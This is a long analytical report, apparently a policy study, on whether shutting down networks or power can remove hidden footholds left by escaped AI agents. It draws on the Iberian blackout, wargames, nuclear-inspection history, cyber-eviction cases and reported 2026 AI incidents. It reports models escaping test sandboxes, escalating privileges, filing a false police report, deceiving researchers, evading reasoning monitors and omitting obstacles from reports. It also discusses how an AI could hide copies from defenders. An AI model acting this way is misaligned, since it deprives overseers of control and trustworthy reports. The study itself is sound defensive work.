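On 28 April 2025, voltage problems led generators to disconnect one after another, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the outage affected nearly 60 million people, and restoring all supplies took about 17 hours. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation by Europe's association of grid operators, calls it the continent's most severe blackout in more than 20 years.

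Officials reported eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout. Four resulted from carbon monoxide or fires, which are common dangers when people turn to generators and candles. To find less obvious deaths, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared the number of people who died with the number expected from earlier years. They estimate 167 additional deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95% range of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the additional deaths in Spain.

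The Spanish figure is uncertain. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 additional deaths over the same three days, with a range from 35 fewer than expected to 330 more. Konstantinoudis and Riou find no clear increase over the whole week, which may be because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

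Other blackouts have raised deaths by a larger percentage than the Iberian blackout did. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research linking the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a rise of about 122% in accidental deaths and 25% in other deaths. After a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11% over three days. The Iberian blackout happened in mild weather, which probably saved lives.

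None of these events shows what a shutdown of several weeks would do. Harm would probably not grow evenly with time, because many people are safe only until a battery or a fuel tank runs out. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, report that portable oxygen machines run for two to eight hours on battery and that most petrol stations could not operate. At least one patient died when a home ventilator failed. A long outage would also interrupt water, food and medicine supplies, and people would begin to die from causes that kill few people in a ten-hour outage.

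The blackout also made it harder for emergency services to respond. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that no ambulance service in Spain had a plan for a blackout. Mobile phone masts failed as their batteries ran down, and in some areas calls to the emergency number did not connect. Managers struggled to reach off-duty staff. Some services had older radios that did not depend on the phone network, but many staff did not know how to use them. In Asturias, emergency calls fell slightly, possibly because people could not get through.

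These failures occurred within hours, even though the grid was undamaged, the rest of Europe's grid was working normally, and no opponent was trying to make things worse. A government planning a shutdown could reduce the harm by telling hospitals and households to prepare, but an AI with access to the news would get the same warning.

### When the damage helps the AI

A shutdown that misses some footholds changes the contest with whatever remains. It may starve a surviving copy of computing power, or it may hurt the defenders more. Let *m* be the factor by which the shutdown multiplies the expected loss from a surviving foothold. If *m* is 0.5, the foothold has become half as dangerous, and if *m* is 2, twice as dangerous. With *q*, *C* and *L* as before, a shutdown is better than leaving the systems running when:

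*q*[1 − *m*(1 − *e*)]*L* > *C*

If *m* is 1, this gives the earlier threshold. The table shows how likely a foothold must be to justify a shutdown when *C* is 50 and *L* is 1,000.

| Share of risk removed (*e*) | Survivor half as dangerous (*m* = 0.5) | No change (*m* = 1) | Survivor twice as dangerous (*m* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7% | 17% | No probability is high enough |
| 60% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 25% |
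| 90% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 6.3% |

A shutdown's effect on the copies that survive hardly matters if the shutdown removes nearly all the risk, but it can determine whether the shutdown is worthwhile if only 30% of the risk is removed. If the surviving copies become twice as dangerous, the shutdown has to remove more than half the risk to do any good, however little it costs.

A shutdown is likely to hurt defenders more than the AI if they rely on the phones and networks they are switching off, while the AI has its own power supply or can stay stored on a disk until power returns. The same is likely if the AI expected the shutdown and prepared implants for the restart. Defenders should do better if the AI depends on a few large data centres and they can still communicate by radio, run hospitals on generators and examine seized machines offline. A government could check most of the conditions on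 its own side before an emergency, but it would know much less about the AI's preparations.

The power company's shutdown would be mild by comparison. Its crews already run the substations by hand, so it could replace the control network without cutting anyone's electricity, and *m* would probably stay close to 1. The decision depends mainly on whether the likely footholds are in the equipment the company would replace.

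The Iberian blackout suggests some preparations for a regional or national shutdown. In ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, the chair of the investigating panel calls the recovery quite rapid but recommends more frequent tests of the equipment that restarts a dead grid. He also wants telecommunications to keep working for at least 24 hours during a widespread outage. That would have been long enough in Spain and Portugal, but a shutdown to find hidden copies might need to last longer, since the power company's investigators have already spent three weeks searching a single network.

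## How decision makers have acted when they could not rule out a hidden threat

The arguments for and against preventive shutdown both rely on assumptions about how people act under uncertainty. Sunstein, for example, expects people to focus on the worst outcome and neglect its probability, which would lead a frightened government to shut down too much. No government has yet had to decide how to respond to hidden copies of an AI. The closest evidence comes from a role-playing exercise, from states that suspected a rival of secretly building weapons, and from AI developers that suspended their own work in 2026.

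### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise that RAND began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

In the first half, participants learn that a cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide, and that some have taken over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

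All four groups worried about further attacks. Participants said that not knowing whether more were coming would move them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive.

Doubt about who was responsible led participants to look for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was. They thought a Chinese attack would call for military mobilisation, while a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China, and the United States could hardly do both. Most of the steps they looked for were forms of protection or containment, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

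Every group wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but participants thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether operators could switch those off separately, or how much a shutdown would harm the public. Many of the companies whose help they needed might be abroad. Some participants wanted physical switches built into machines, in case an intruder had already compromised the software. Participants' ideas for attacking the rogue agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, a co-author of the report, thinks probably wouldn't work. Officials who can't shut down particular systems may have to choose between a very broad shutdown and none.

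The AI in the scenario never communicated with anyone. Participants said they needed to understand its motives and psychology better to communicate with it, so at least some were interested in talking. But because nobody offered them a settlement, the exercise could barely test whether they would have accepted one.

Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to learn what information, capabilities and plans officials would need in such a crisis, not to measure the effect of doubt. They do not report how many participants favoured each option, and the exercise had no control group, such as one that knew no further attacks were coming. The scenario already had the government considering a shutdown of digital systems, so participants did not have to come up with the idea. They also faced no consequences for recommending harsh measures.

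The AI agents had killed people before anyone discussed what to do about them. The power company's managers are considering a foothold that has done no damage and may not exist, so they would probably feel less pressure to act. Doubt can also slow people down, as it did in the European exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues describe.

RAND may give later groups a way to identify the attacker quickly. If those groups chose milder measures than the first four did, that would be better evidence that uncertainty leads people to choose harsh ones.

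### Iraq in 2003

Governments have made similar decisions with far more at stake. In 2002 the United States accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. The suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and inspectors had uncovered a large, concealed nuclear programme there after the 1991 Gulf War. US intelligence agencies stated in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons again, though the State Department's analysts doubted the claims about nuclear weapons.

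United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found a few empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme.

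Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, could not be as reassuring. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and could not fully document the destruction. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," Blix said in February, but he could not rule out that they did. He wanted several more months, but the United States and its allies invaded that March.

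The formula for residual probability helps to explain why the inspections changed few minds in Washington. Someone who was 90% sure that Iraq had the weapons, and who thought inspectors had an even chance of finding them, would still be about 82% sure after a search that found nothing. Vice President Cheney had gone further in August 2002, saying that the return of inspectors would provide "no assurance whatsoever", which amounts to assuming that a search had no chance of finding the weapons.

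After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 people, searched the country with access to captured documents and officials. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and had left others unsure whether he had weapons, partly to deter Iran. American troops later found thousands of chemical shells from before 1991. These were probably leftovers that Iraq had lost track of, like the saved model that OpenAI overlooked for six days.

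Scholars disagree about why the United States invaded Iraq. Melvyn Leffler's *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) emphasises fear of another attack after 11 September 2001 and overconfidence in American power. Ahsan Butt's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019) argues that American leaders mainly wanted to demonstrate their power and discourage other challengers. If Butt is right, the invasion is weak evidence of how leaders act when they cannot rule out a hidden threat.

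Leffler's account better fits Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a state may strike without conclusive evidence because it fears a secret build-up. But even if Leffler is right, it is unclear whether American leaders knew how uncertain they were. In the same August speech, Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had the weapons. Leaders who treat a suspicion as a certainty before they decide will not consider how much a search has lowered the probability that it is true.

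Iraq destroyed weapons without keeping proper records, and so lost its best means of proving they were gone. Operators could make the same mistake. If the power company wiped its suspect machines without first copying their disks, its managers might never be able to show what the agent had or had not left there.

### Osirak in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for nuclear weapons and might use those weapons against Israel.

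IAEA inspectors had found no breach of Iraq's obligations. But their job was to check the nuclear material Iraq declared, and they could not establish how Iraq would use the reactor in later years. One inspector, Roger Richter, resigned after the raid and told the US Senate that Iraq could have evaded the agency's checks. Others replied that secret production would have been difficult with French technicians working at the site.

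Begin also had a reason to strike before the reactor was running. After that, bombing it could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so waiting for better evidence would have made a strike much harder to justify. Defenders have a similar reason to hurry when an AI has just escaped and has no backups yet. Begin's opponents suspected that he had timed the strike to help him in Israel's election three weeks later.

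Iraqi records and interviews have since supported parts of both sides' arguments. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Hal Brands and David Palkki, 2011) uses captured records to show that Saddam hoped nuclear weapons would help him fight a conventional war against Israel. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had not firmly committed to building a bomb before the raid. After the raid, Saddam began a secret effort to enrich uranium, with much more money and staff.

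Supporters of the raid can answer that it still delayed Iraq, and that the 1991 war interrupted the secret programme before it produced a weapon. But the raid left Israel with several hidden targets in place of a visible one, and inspectors who entered Iraq in 1991 found large enrichment facilities that Western intelligence had missed. Begin may therefore have been right about Saddam's ambitions and still made the threat harder to find. A government that destroyed the computers it knew an AI was using could cause the same problem if other AIs responded by hiding copies.

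### When verification reduced the pressure to act

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed this in March 1993. South Africa then let IAEA inspectors visit any site they reasonably asked to see, interview staff, and compare the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium that remained. Inspectors also watched workers disable the shafts dug for nuclear tests.

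Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign that any of South Africa's nuclear material was missing, though the agency acknowledged that it is hard to prove a country's inventory is complete. South Africa had destroyed many of its weapons documents, as Iraq had, but its production records survived and its officials helped the inspectors interpret them. Its government also had little reason to keep a hidden weapon, because the military threats that had led it to build nuclear weapons had faded and it was negotiating an end to apartheid. Other governments accepted the result. Verification removed a suspicion, but it did not prevent a war, since no state was preparing to attack South Africa.

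In 1992 IAEA inspectors found evidence that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. By June 1994 the Pentagon had drawn up plans to strike the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang, and that October North Korea agreed to freeze the complex and let inspectors monitor it. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building another nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let an American team visit in May 1999, and the team found empty tunnels.

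The freeze at Yongbyon lasted until late 2002. By then the United States had accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium elsewhere, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agreement had prevented a strike and kept one known source of plutonium out of use for eight years, but inspectors could give little assurance about sites they had never seen. An AI's partial list of footholds would likewise give little assurance about those it left out.

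### The developers' pauses in 2026

The AI developers' decisions in 2026 involved real AI systems that had already broken out of tests. On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that the company paused some work and slowed the model's development in response. Doubt clearly led to preventive action here, but it was doubt about what the model could do rather than whether it had left anything behind.

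Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then decided, one workload at a time, which could resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

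A second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post. When its permitted search tool didn't help, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this in less than 15 minutes. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued until someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided never to resume training the model involved.

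OpenAI resumed training the other models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and the company fixed these before restarting. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, in a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

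This was better evidence than a quiet period would have been, because the testers were looking for ways out. But a capable agent might still find a non-trivial route, and nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed all the repairs. METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

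The tests also checked only whether agents could escape in future, so they could not show whether agents that had escaped earlier had left anything on other people's systems. OpenAI resumed training before it had finished reviewing its models' past activity. By the time it announced the restart, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions.

OpenAI kept one restriction. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them stored web pages to practise on instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that the company has not explained what those safeguards would be. People inside and outside the company may therefore disagree about when it has met the condition.

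### A shelved model and its successor

In late September OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was responding to behaviour it had observed, so this decision is weaker evidence than the August pause of how decision makers act under doubt.

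OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was less than two months after the company held back the earlier version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, cites the shelved model and the training pauses as examples of how the company paces its work to meet its safety standards.

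*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Each of these changes makes a clean test result less informative. They would also make it harder to trust such a model's account of what it had left on a network.

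### Anthropic's suspensions

Anthropic paused some of its work after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as a temporary halt to reinforcement learning, like OpenAI's.

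NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* gives more detail from the company's stock market filing. Four models reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, used it to become an administrator, obtained further credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic suspended certain security evaluations of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk training environments. It said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

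The filing also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a new model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic later told TechCrunch that this six-week delay was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay was still preventive, but the company was worried about theft rather than an AI that might already have escaped.

Anthropic resumed external security evaluations, with new safeguards, about a month after suspending them, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). The company later found more misconduct in a review of its models' past activity. In one case, an agent had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic then removed live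 internet access from all its internal evaluations of agents until it was confident that it could control and track them. In tests, new tools had blocked scenarios like the known incidents. This is some evidence that the same failures will not recur, but agents might find other ways around their restrictions.

The table shows where the main measures stood by December 2026.

| Measure | Status by December 2026 | Basis for resuming, or condition for doing so |
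|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause in August | Ended | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's training pause in September | Ended on 1 October | Break-out tests by its own agents, followed by repairs |
| Training of the model involved in September | Permanently stopped | None |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Abandoned, with a successor released on 17 November | OpenAI's tests of the successor |
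| Anthropic's external security evaluations | Resumed after about a month | New safeguards |
| Live internet access in OpenAI's advanced training | Still withheld | Better safeguards, not yet specified |
| Live internet access in Anthropic's internal agent evaluations | Withheld since the autumn | Confidence that it can control and track agents |

Both companies had commercial reasons to restart quickly. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. OpenAI has said that its pause set it back against competitors, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. A developer has a reason to keep its pause short if it doubts that rivals will pause too, even when the concerns that led to the pause remain.

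Neither company had stopped releasing models altogether. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that staff at both were discussing whether to keep some future models internal or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic noted that keeping a model internal does not remove the risk, and the footholds that agents left in OpenAI's own network support this.

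### Why some responses were milder than others

Participants in the exercise tended to favour disruptive action, two governments used force, and the developers mostly paused and restarted. The developers had much easier options than the governments, so this difference does not by itself show that developers are calmer. OpenAI owned the computers it was worried about and could stop a run without anyone's permission. Israel could not switch off Osirak, and the United States could not make Saddam Hussein produce records he did not have.

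The historical cases also make suspicion seem to lead to attack more often than it does, because people remember the attacks best. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, but President Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examined such decisions between 1941 and 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, when they had recently fought the country concerned, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had opposing foreign policies. These factors affect how dangerous a weapon would be in a rival's hands, but they do not measure how certain anyone is that it exists. By analogy, a government's decision about whether to shut down infrastructure might depend more on its view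 of the AI's aims than on the result of a forensic search.

The developers' decisions are the only ones here that involved real AI agents, but they are weak evidence of what people would do once an AI had spread beyond its owner's control. Exercises can simulate that situation, but participants know it is invented. States have faced comparable decisions about other states, with targets they did not control and serious consequences if they were wrong. Unlike an AI, however, another state has a government to negotiate with and cannot copy itself.

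The power company's managers are in much the same position as the developers. They control the suspect network and can reverse what they have done so far, so they have little reason to destroy it merely because they are unsure. They may be more tempted to restart it too soon than to destroy it. A government that suspected there were copies on servers in another country would be closer to Israel's position in 1981, with less access to evidence and fewer reversible options.

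## What removing human intruders has shown about proving a network clean

Security teams have spent years removing foreign spies from networks, and each time they had to decide whether the spies were gone. Their experience is the best available guide to what the power company's managers can expect from a search and how much doubt other organisations have accepted. Investigators link the four intrusions discussed here to Russia or China.

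### SolarWinds and the conditions for reconnecting

As early as January 2019, Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helped many US agencies manage their networks. In 2020 they inserted malicious code into Orion updates. The code stayed dormant for about two weeks after a customer installed the update. A security firm found the first evidence in November 2020, up to 22 months after the break-in. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites estimates that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code and that the intruders exploited fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

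On 13 December 2020, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued emergency order *ED 21-01*, requiring agencies to disconnect the suspect versions of Orion at once. They then had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, assume that the intruders had left further ways back in, and rebuild those machines from trusted sources. This rule came close to assuming the worst case, and CISA withdrew it after less than four weeks.

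On 6 January 2021 CISA replaced the rule with three categories based on evidence. Agencies that had never run the affected versions could keep using Orion. Agencies that had run them, but could show forensically that the malicious code had done no more than contact its makers, could rebuild Orion and resume. Agencies where the intruders had gone further had to keep the affected machines disconnected and consult CISA.

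An agency that rebuilt Orion had to install a new version on a fresh operating system, change every credential the old one had used, block its traffic to the public internet, and keep its logs for at least 180 days. It also had to accept the remaining risk. The National Security Agency had checked that the new version did not contain the known malicious code, but CISA warned that it might still be unsafe because the intruders had probably learned enough about Orion to find flaws nobody else knew about.

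In May 2021 CISA published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* for the worst-affected networks. It requires an agency to disconnect from the internet for three to five days, remove the implants it has found, and replace its passwords and keys. Staff should wipe and reinstall any machine the intruders altered, but may not need to if the intruders only read its data. If staff cannot confirm that every use of a credential was legitimate, they should assume the intruders hold the most powerful credentials on the affected server.

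The decision to reconnect then "depends on senior leadership's confidence in the actions taken". Agencies must report the risk they think remains and keep watching for the intruders' return. CISA sets no maximum probability that intruders remain and does not ask for proof that the network is clean. When it announced the guidance, CISA (2021) said the aim was to help organisations "reduce the likelihood" that an intruder keeps a foothold.

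Some agencies were better able to search than others. Of the 23 agencies whose reports GAO collected, eleven had enough records to understand what might have happened in their cloud systems over the previous 180 days, and six did not. A clean result from one of those six was much weaker evidence that its network was clean, and might not have justified reconnecting.

GAO concluded that the intruders "may have established undiscovered persistent access" in agencies and companies. CISA closed its emergency order in January 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). According to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*, CISA decided that the order had achieved its objectives and no longer matched the current risk. That decision was about whether the order was still useful, so agencies could not take it as evidence that no foothold remained.

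Intruders may also return without using anything they left behind. The security firm Volexity reported in December 2020 that the same group had spent several years undetected in an American think tank's network. After investigators expelled the group, it broke in twice more, the second time through Orion.

The costs are only partly known. SolarWinds spent $18 million to $19 million on investigation and repairs in the first quarter of 2021, according to Tech Newsday's *SolarWinds Says Hack Cost at Least $18 Million* (2021). Bloomberg Law's *Insurers’ Bill for SolarWinds Hack Estimated at Just $90 Million* (2021) notes that many victims were federal agencies, which don't usually buy insurance against hacks. The agencies' largest costs were probably staff time and disruption. CISA's advice to leaders in *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021)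 calls full eviction "costly, highly challenging, and complex".

### Barracuda and equipment that nobody could clean

Barracuda Networks sells appliances that filter email. Intruders began exploiting a flaw in them in October 2022, and the company released a patch on 20 May 2023. According to Urgent Communications' *Barracuda warns all of its ESG appliances need urgent rip & replace*, Barracuda had decided by 6 June that the patch and a clean-up program were not enough. It told customers to replace every compromised appliance, including patched ones.

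ITPro's *FBI alerts Barracuda customers after ineffective patch* explains that Barracuda could not guarantee it had removed the malicious code. The security firm Rapid7, quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Barracuda Urges Replacement of ESG Devices*, inferred that even wiping an appliance might leave the intruders with access. The FBI later warned that Barracuda's patch had been ineffective.

This is a small example of destroying equipment because nobody could show it was clean. But Barracuda had evidence that intruders had entered the appliances it wanted replaced. Krebs on Security (2023) notes that the company did not think all its appliances were compromised, and that it supplied the new ones free of charge, though customers had to install them. Replacing one appliance also costs much less than closing a network. If replacement costs 1 on the scale used earlier, where a foothold left in place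 costs 1,000, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a foothold is above 0.1%.

Replacing an appliance could still fail to remove the intruders. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Barracuda, reported in August 2023 that the intruders had responded to the clean-up by installing more persistent implants on selected victims' systems. One of these implants could spread to a new appliance if the customer restored the old appliance's settings from a backup.

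### Why software cannot vouch for itself

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the underlying problem in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example is a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code that computers run. Suppose someone alters a compiler in two ways. When it translates the program that checks passwords, it makes that program accept a secret password as well. When it translates a new version of itself, it adds both alterations to the new version.

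The culprit can then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads that source code will find nothing wrong, yet the altered compiler will still insert the alterations into any new compiler it is used to build. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not create themselves, however carefully they check its source. He added that someone could make similar changes at lower levels, including in the code built into hardware, where they would be even harder to find.

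A search of a suspect machine has the same weakness. If the power company's investigators run a scanner on it, the scanner gets its list of files from the operating system, and an altered operating system could leave some out. The investigators need a known-good state from outside the machine to compare it with, which can be hard to obtain. SolarWinds' customers could have compared their Orion updates with the vendor's copies and found no difference, because the intruders had altered the software before the vendor sent it out.

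David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, proposed a partial answer in 2005 called diverse double-compiling. It tests whether a suspect compiler matches its source code, using a second compiler from an unrelated developer:

1. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code. The result should behave as the source code says, although its machine code will look different from the suspect's.
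2. That result translates the same source code again.
3. Investigators compare the output of this second translation with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the two are identical, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source code does not account for. The second compiler can have flaws, as long as it does not contain the same hidden alteration. The method also needs a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler later applied the method successfully to GCC, a widely used compiler. A match does not prove that the source code is harmless, but people can read the source code to check.

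The method assumes that nobody has altered two unrelated tools in the same way, instead of relying on trust in one tool. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing the alteration, the chance that both did would be 0.01%. An intruder that had access to both tools could defeat the test, which is a greater worry with an AI that has had access to many systems.

The method is also hard to apply to an AI model. Developers can compare a running copy's weights with a stored original, but they have no readable source code that shows what the original will do. Retraining the model would not normally produce identical weights either.

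### Volt Typhoon and the purpose of a foothold

In February 2024 the United States and several allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. CISA (2024) reported signs that the group had kept footholds in some networks for "at least five years". Volt Typhoon relies heavily on valid accounts, so much of its activity looks like ordinary work.

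The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version of the agencies' guidance, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, likewise urges operators to strengthen their systems and hunt for similar activity. But the agencies did not define when a victim could call its network clean, so operators had to decide for themselves when to stop looking, and they bore most of the cost.

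Deleting Volt Typhoon's code from known routers had limited effect. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed the code from hundreds of small routers that the group used to relay its traffic. That November, the security firm SecurityScorecard reported that the group had rebuilt the relay network. Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency was more positive in July 2025, when she said that the group had failed to stay quietly in American networks. But she could judge only by the footholds that investigators had found.

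American agencies believe that Volt Typhoon wanted to be ready for a "major crisis or conflict", as quoted in TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years*. Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory* explains that they inferred this from the group's choice of targets and its behaviour, which did not look like spying. They could not tell the group's intention from the footholds themselves.

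In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that such intentions are often hard to judge. States break into a rival's networks long before any conflict, because a serious cyberattack takes time to prepare. They also break in for defensive reasons, such as learning what the rival is planning. A state that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell these aims apart, and the intruder could use access gained for spying in a later attack. Each state may therefore assume the worst and respond with intrusions of its own, which frighten the other. GAO similarly says that the Russians behind the SolarWinds breach mainly wanted information, but could have used the same access for far more destructive operations.

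An intruder's target can help show whether the intruder is spying or preparing for sabotage. Suppose investigators think the two are equally likely, and that saboteurs would be eight times as likely as spies to break into a water company. Finding an intruder there raises the probability of sabotage to about 89%. If spies and saboteurs would be equally likely to break into a telephone company, finding an intruder there leaves the probability at 50%.

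Talking to the suspected state can also help. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that American officials had raised the infrastructure intrusions with Chinese officials in Geneva the previous December. The Americans took the Chinese officials' vague reply as an indirect admission and a warning about US support for Taiwan. An AI's footholds can be as ambiguous as a state's. OpenAI's agents, for example, left accounts and keys behind while trying to do well on a test.

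### Salt Typhoon and the meaning of "contained"

Salt Typhoon, another group that American officials link to China, entered at least nine US telecommunications companies. Total Telecom reports that the group obtained records of calls and texts from millions of customers and reached the systems that carriers use for police wiretaps. China denies involvement. The intrusions became public in autumn 2024, and a later advisory from the United States and its allies traced related activity back to at least 2021.

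Officials and companies soon disagreed about whether the intruders were gone. In early December 2024, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said that none of the affected companies had fully removed them. Senator Mark Warner had already said that removing them would mean replacing thousands of old routers and switches, according to APH Networks' *AT&T, Verizon No Longer Detecting 'Salt Typhoon' Activity on Their Networks*.

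By the end of the month, AT&T said it could detect no state-backed activity in its networks "at this time". Verizon said it had contained the incident and that an independent security firm had confirmed this, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. US officials had already said they could not predict how long removing the threat nationwide would take, according to Fortune (2024).

These statements do not necessarily conflict. A company that detects no activity today may still have an unused foothold in its network. CyberScoop later reported that officials still considered Salt Typhoon active in US networks, and that experts thought the companies had described only one moment in time. The Verge Today's *Salt typhoon telecom hackers are not actively infiltrating information* relays a subsequent interview in which the head of the FBI's cyber division called the hackers "largely contained" and "dormant",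 though neither term means that defenders have removed them.

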